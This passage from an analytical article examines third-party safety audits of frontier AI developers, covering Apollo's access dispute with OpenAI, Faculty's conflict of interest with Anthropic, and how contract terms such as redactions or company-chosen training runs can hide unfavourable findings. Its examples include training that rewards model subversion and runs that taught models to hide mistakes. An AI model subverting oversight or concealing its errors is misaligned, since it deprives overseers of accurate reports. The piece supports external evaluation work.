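Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo complained that OpenAI was offering less than it had promised. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told Axios that OpenAI had acted on safety and not merely talked about it.

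Chen's word "initial" suggests that Apollo might get more later. But OpenAI had already published what Apollo would receive in the first stage of its assessment, including access to selected public and unreleased models and saved versions from their training. If Meinke is right, OpenAI was offering less than that. Outsiders would need to see the offer to know whether he is right.

Access to part of one model's training might let Apollo judge whether that part rewarded subversion, but it would not be enough to judge whether other models had attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them. Nightingale also concluded that the access offered was insufficient for the claims Apollo was supposed to assess.

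Apollo's willingness to complain in public is some evidence of its independence, since an evaluator that cared only about keeping its client would have stayed silent. Publicity is also one of the few ways an evaluator can put pressure on a company that is free to end the project, though OpenAI can fairly object to negotiation through the press.

### What Anthropic has agreed to

In September Anthropic named Faculty, which belongs to the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Stan and earlier coverage in The Next Web, Anthropic is paying Faculty and acknowledged in its announcement that such an arrangement shouldn't work this way.

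Faculty's owner, Accenture, also does business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two announced a partnership to help companies adopt Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. The partnership appears to conflict with the Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. A critical report from Faculty could hurt Accenture's sales, though that doesn't mean Faculty will write a dishonest one. If Anthropic treats Faculty as one of the new firms whose reports it can approve, it will both pay the evaluator and approve its conclusions.

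METR's redacted assessment in November is so far a better example of what Anthropic will accept, because METR was unpaid and free to state its main conclusions. METR had started work a month before the September pledge, so Anthropic may offer different terms in future. But under terms like these, a company can keep a promise not to edit findings and still redact the evidence readers need to check them.

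### Secrets worth protecting

Developers have good reasons to worry about losing secrets. A better training method can save a developer billions of dollars in computing costs, and someone who understands the method can carry it to a competitor without taking any documents. Evaluators pose an unusual risk because they may go straight from one developer to another. Unlike an employee who changes jobs, an evaluation group may also have people inside two companies at once.

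Reuters also quoted a person with knowledge of past dealings as saying that crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Apollo's first report will be about this kind of information. To judge whether training rewarded subversion, its team has to know what OpenAI rewards, which a competitor would also like to know.

Developers already face a similar risk from their own staff. Korbak worked at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI, and Coxon worked for both companies. California, where both are based, doesn't generally enforce agreements not to join a competitor. Suppose 200 employees know a training method worth $2 billion to a rival, and each has an independent 1% chance of taking it there. The chance that at least one does is about 87%. Six evaluators with the same 1% chance would raise that chance by less than one percentage point, at an expected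 cost to the company of about $16 million.

If only ten employees know the method, the same six evaluators raise the chance of a leak by about five percentage points, and the average cost exceeds $100 million. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a company should be strictest about the few secrets it also keeps from most of its own staff. It has a much weaker case for withholding something that hundreds of employees know, unless evaluators are far more likely than employees to leak it.

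Some precautions protect secrets without hindering the evaluation much. Evaluators can work on the company's devices, disclose their conflicts of interest and accept a cooling-off period before they join a competitor. A ban on working at two companies at once is also reasonable for individuals, but the same ban on a whole organisation would prevent studies like METR's risk report on four developers and worsen the shortage of evaluators.

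Having employees watch evaluators at work is harder to defend. Observers might stop someone from copying a document, but logs on the company's own computers can do much of that. Observers would also discourage staff from speaking frankly and show the company what the evaluators are looking for. If a developer insists on an observer during sensitive work, it could use one who reports only security breaches and stays out of interviews.

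### Terms that can hide an unfavourable finding

The most obvious danger is giving the company a right to approve an evaluator's whole report. The company can then delay publication until the model has been on sale for months, or keep asking for changes until the evaluators drop a sentence it finds awkward. OpenAI's older contracts gave it this right. Apollo's agreement is better because it lets OpenAI request only redactions.

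Even so, OpenAI can remove the evidence for an unfavourable finding while leaving the finding in place. Suppose Apollo reports that training probably rewarded subversion, and OpenAI redacts all the examples. Readers would know the conclusion but not whether it rests on two ambiguous episodes or 2,000 clear ones. OpenAI could then publicly dispute the finding, and Apollo couldn't answer with its best evidence. A fairer contract would bar the company from publicly disputing a finding whose evidence it had redacted, or would let a neutral expert read the full version and say who was right.

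Requiring attestation can protect secrets and improve accuracy. Employees may speak loosely or know only part of a story, and a formal statement gives readers a claim they can hold the company to. But the company chooses which statements to confirm. It can confirm one employee's remark that a monitor worked well and decline to confirm another's that staff had switched it off. Apollo could report the refusal, but its readers would not learn what the employee had said.

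Choosing what evaluators examine may be the most effective way for a developer to avoid bad news, because it has nothing to redact if they never see evidence of a problem. Suppose a developer has completed 20 training runs, and two of them taught models to hide mistakes. Evaluators who choose three runs at random have a 28% chance of including at least one of the two. A developer that knows which runs went wrong can reduce that chance to zero by making the choice itself.

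METR's assignment covers only one training run, but it is better designed than that may suggest. OpenAI picked the run by a simple rule, that it be the largest reinforcement learning run so far, so the company can't easily swap it for one it knows to be clean. The result will be weak evidence about smaller runs, any of which could have gone badly wrong. To learn about those too, an evaluator could examine the largest run and a few others chosen at random.

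OpenAI announced the agreement with Apollo while it could still decide how much access to give, and it got credit for inviting in outsiders who had not yet seen much. Evaluators could refuse to let a company announce a project until both sides have signed a list of the models, records and staff the project covers.

### How a reader can tell the difference

Readers can't see what a company has redacted, but they can learn a good deal from the company's reasons and from the evaluators' own statement on whether the missing material would change the conclusions. A redaction is more suspicious if it removes the number of incidents or the date staff first learned of a problem, since a rival could seldom use either to build a better model.

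Comparing how often a company confirms good and bad news would be a stronger test. Suppose Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm 20 reassuring statements and 20 worrying ones made by employees. If OpenAI confirms 18 of the reassuring statements but only six of the worrying ones, it may be protecting its reputation as well as its secrets. The gap could also arise because the worrying statements are less accurate or involve more sensitive systems. Apollo could publish the two totals without revealing what anyone had said, and a large gap would justify asking an outsider to review the refusals.

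The same method works for access. Evaluators can publish their original plan and list what access they requested and received. Apollo Research considers its right to describe the limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", an essential part of its agreement. That right has already helped outsiders, who could compare Meinke's complaint in December with the planned scope that Apollo and OpenAI had published in November.

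Disclosing refusals doesn't give evaluators any more access, and a company that cares little about criticism can keep refusing. Disclosure is also useful only if evaluators know what to ask for. A team that can't speak freely with most employees may never hear of a training run or an ignored warning that it should have asked about, so a short list of refusals is reassuring only if the evaluators were free to find out what existed.
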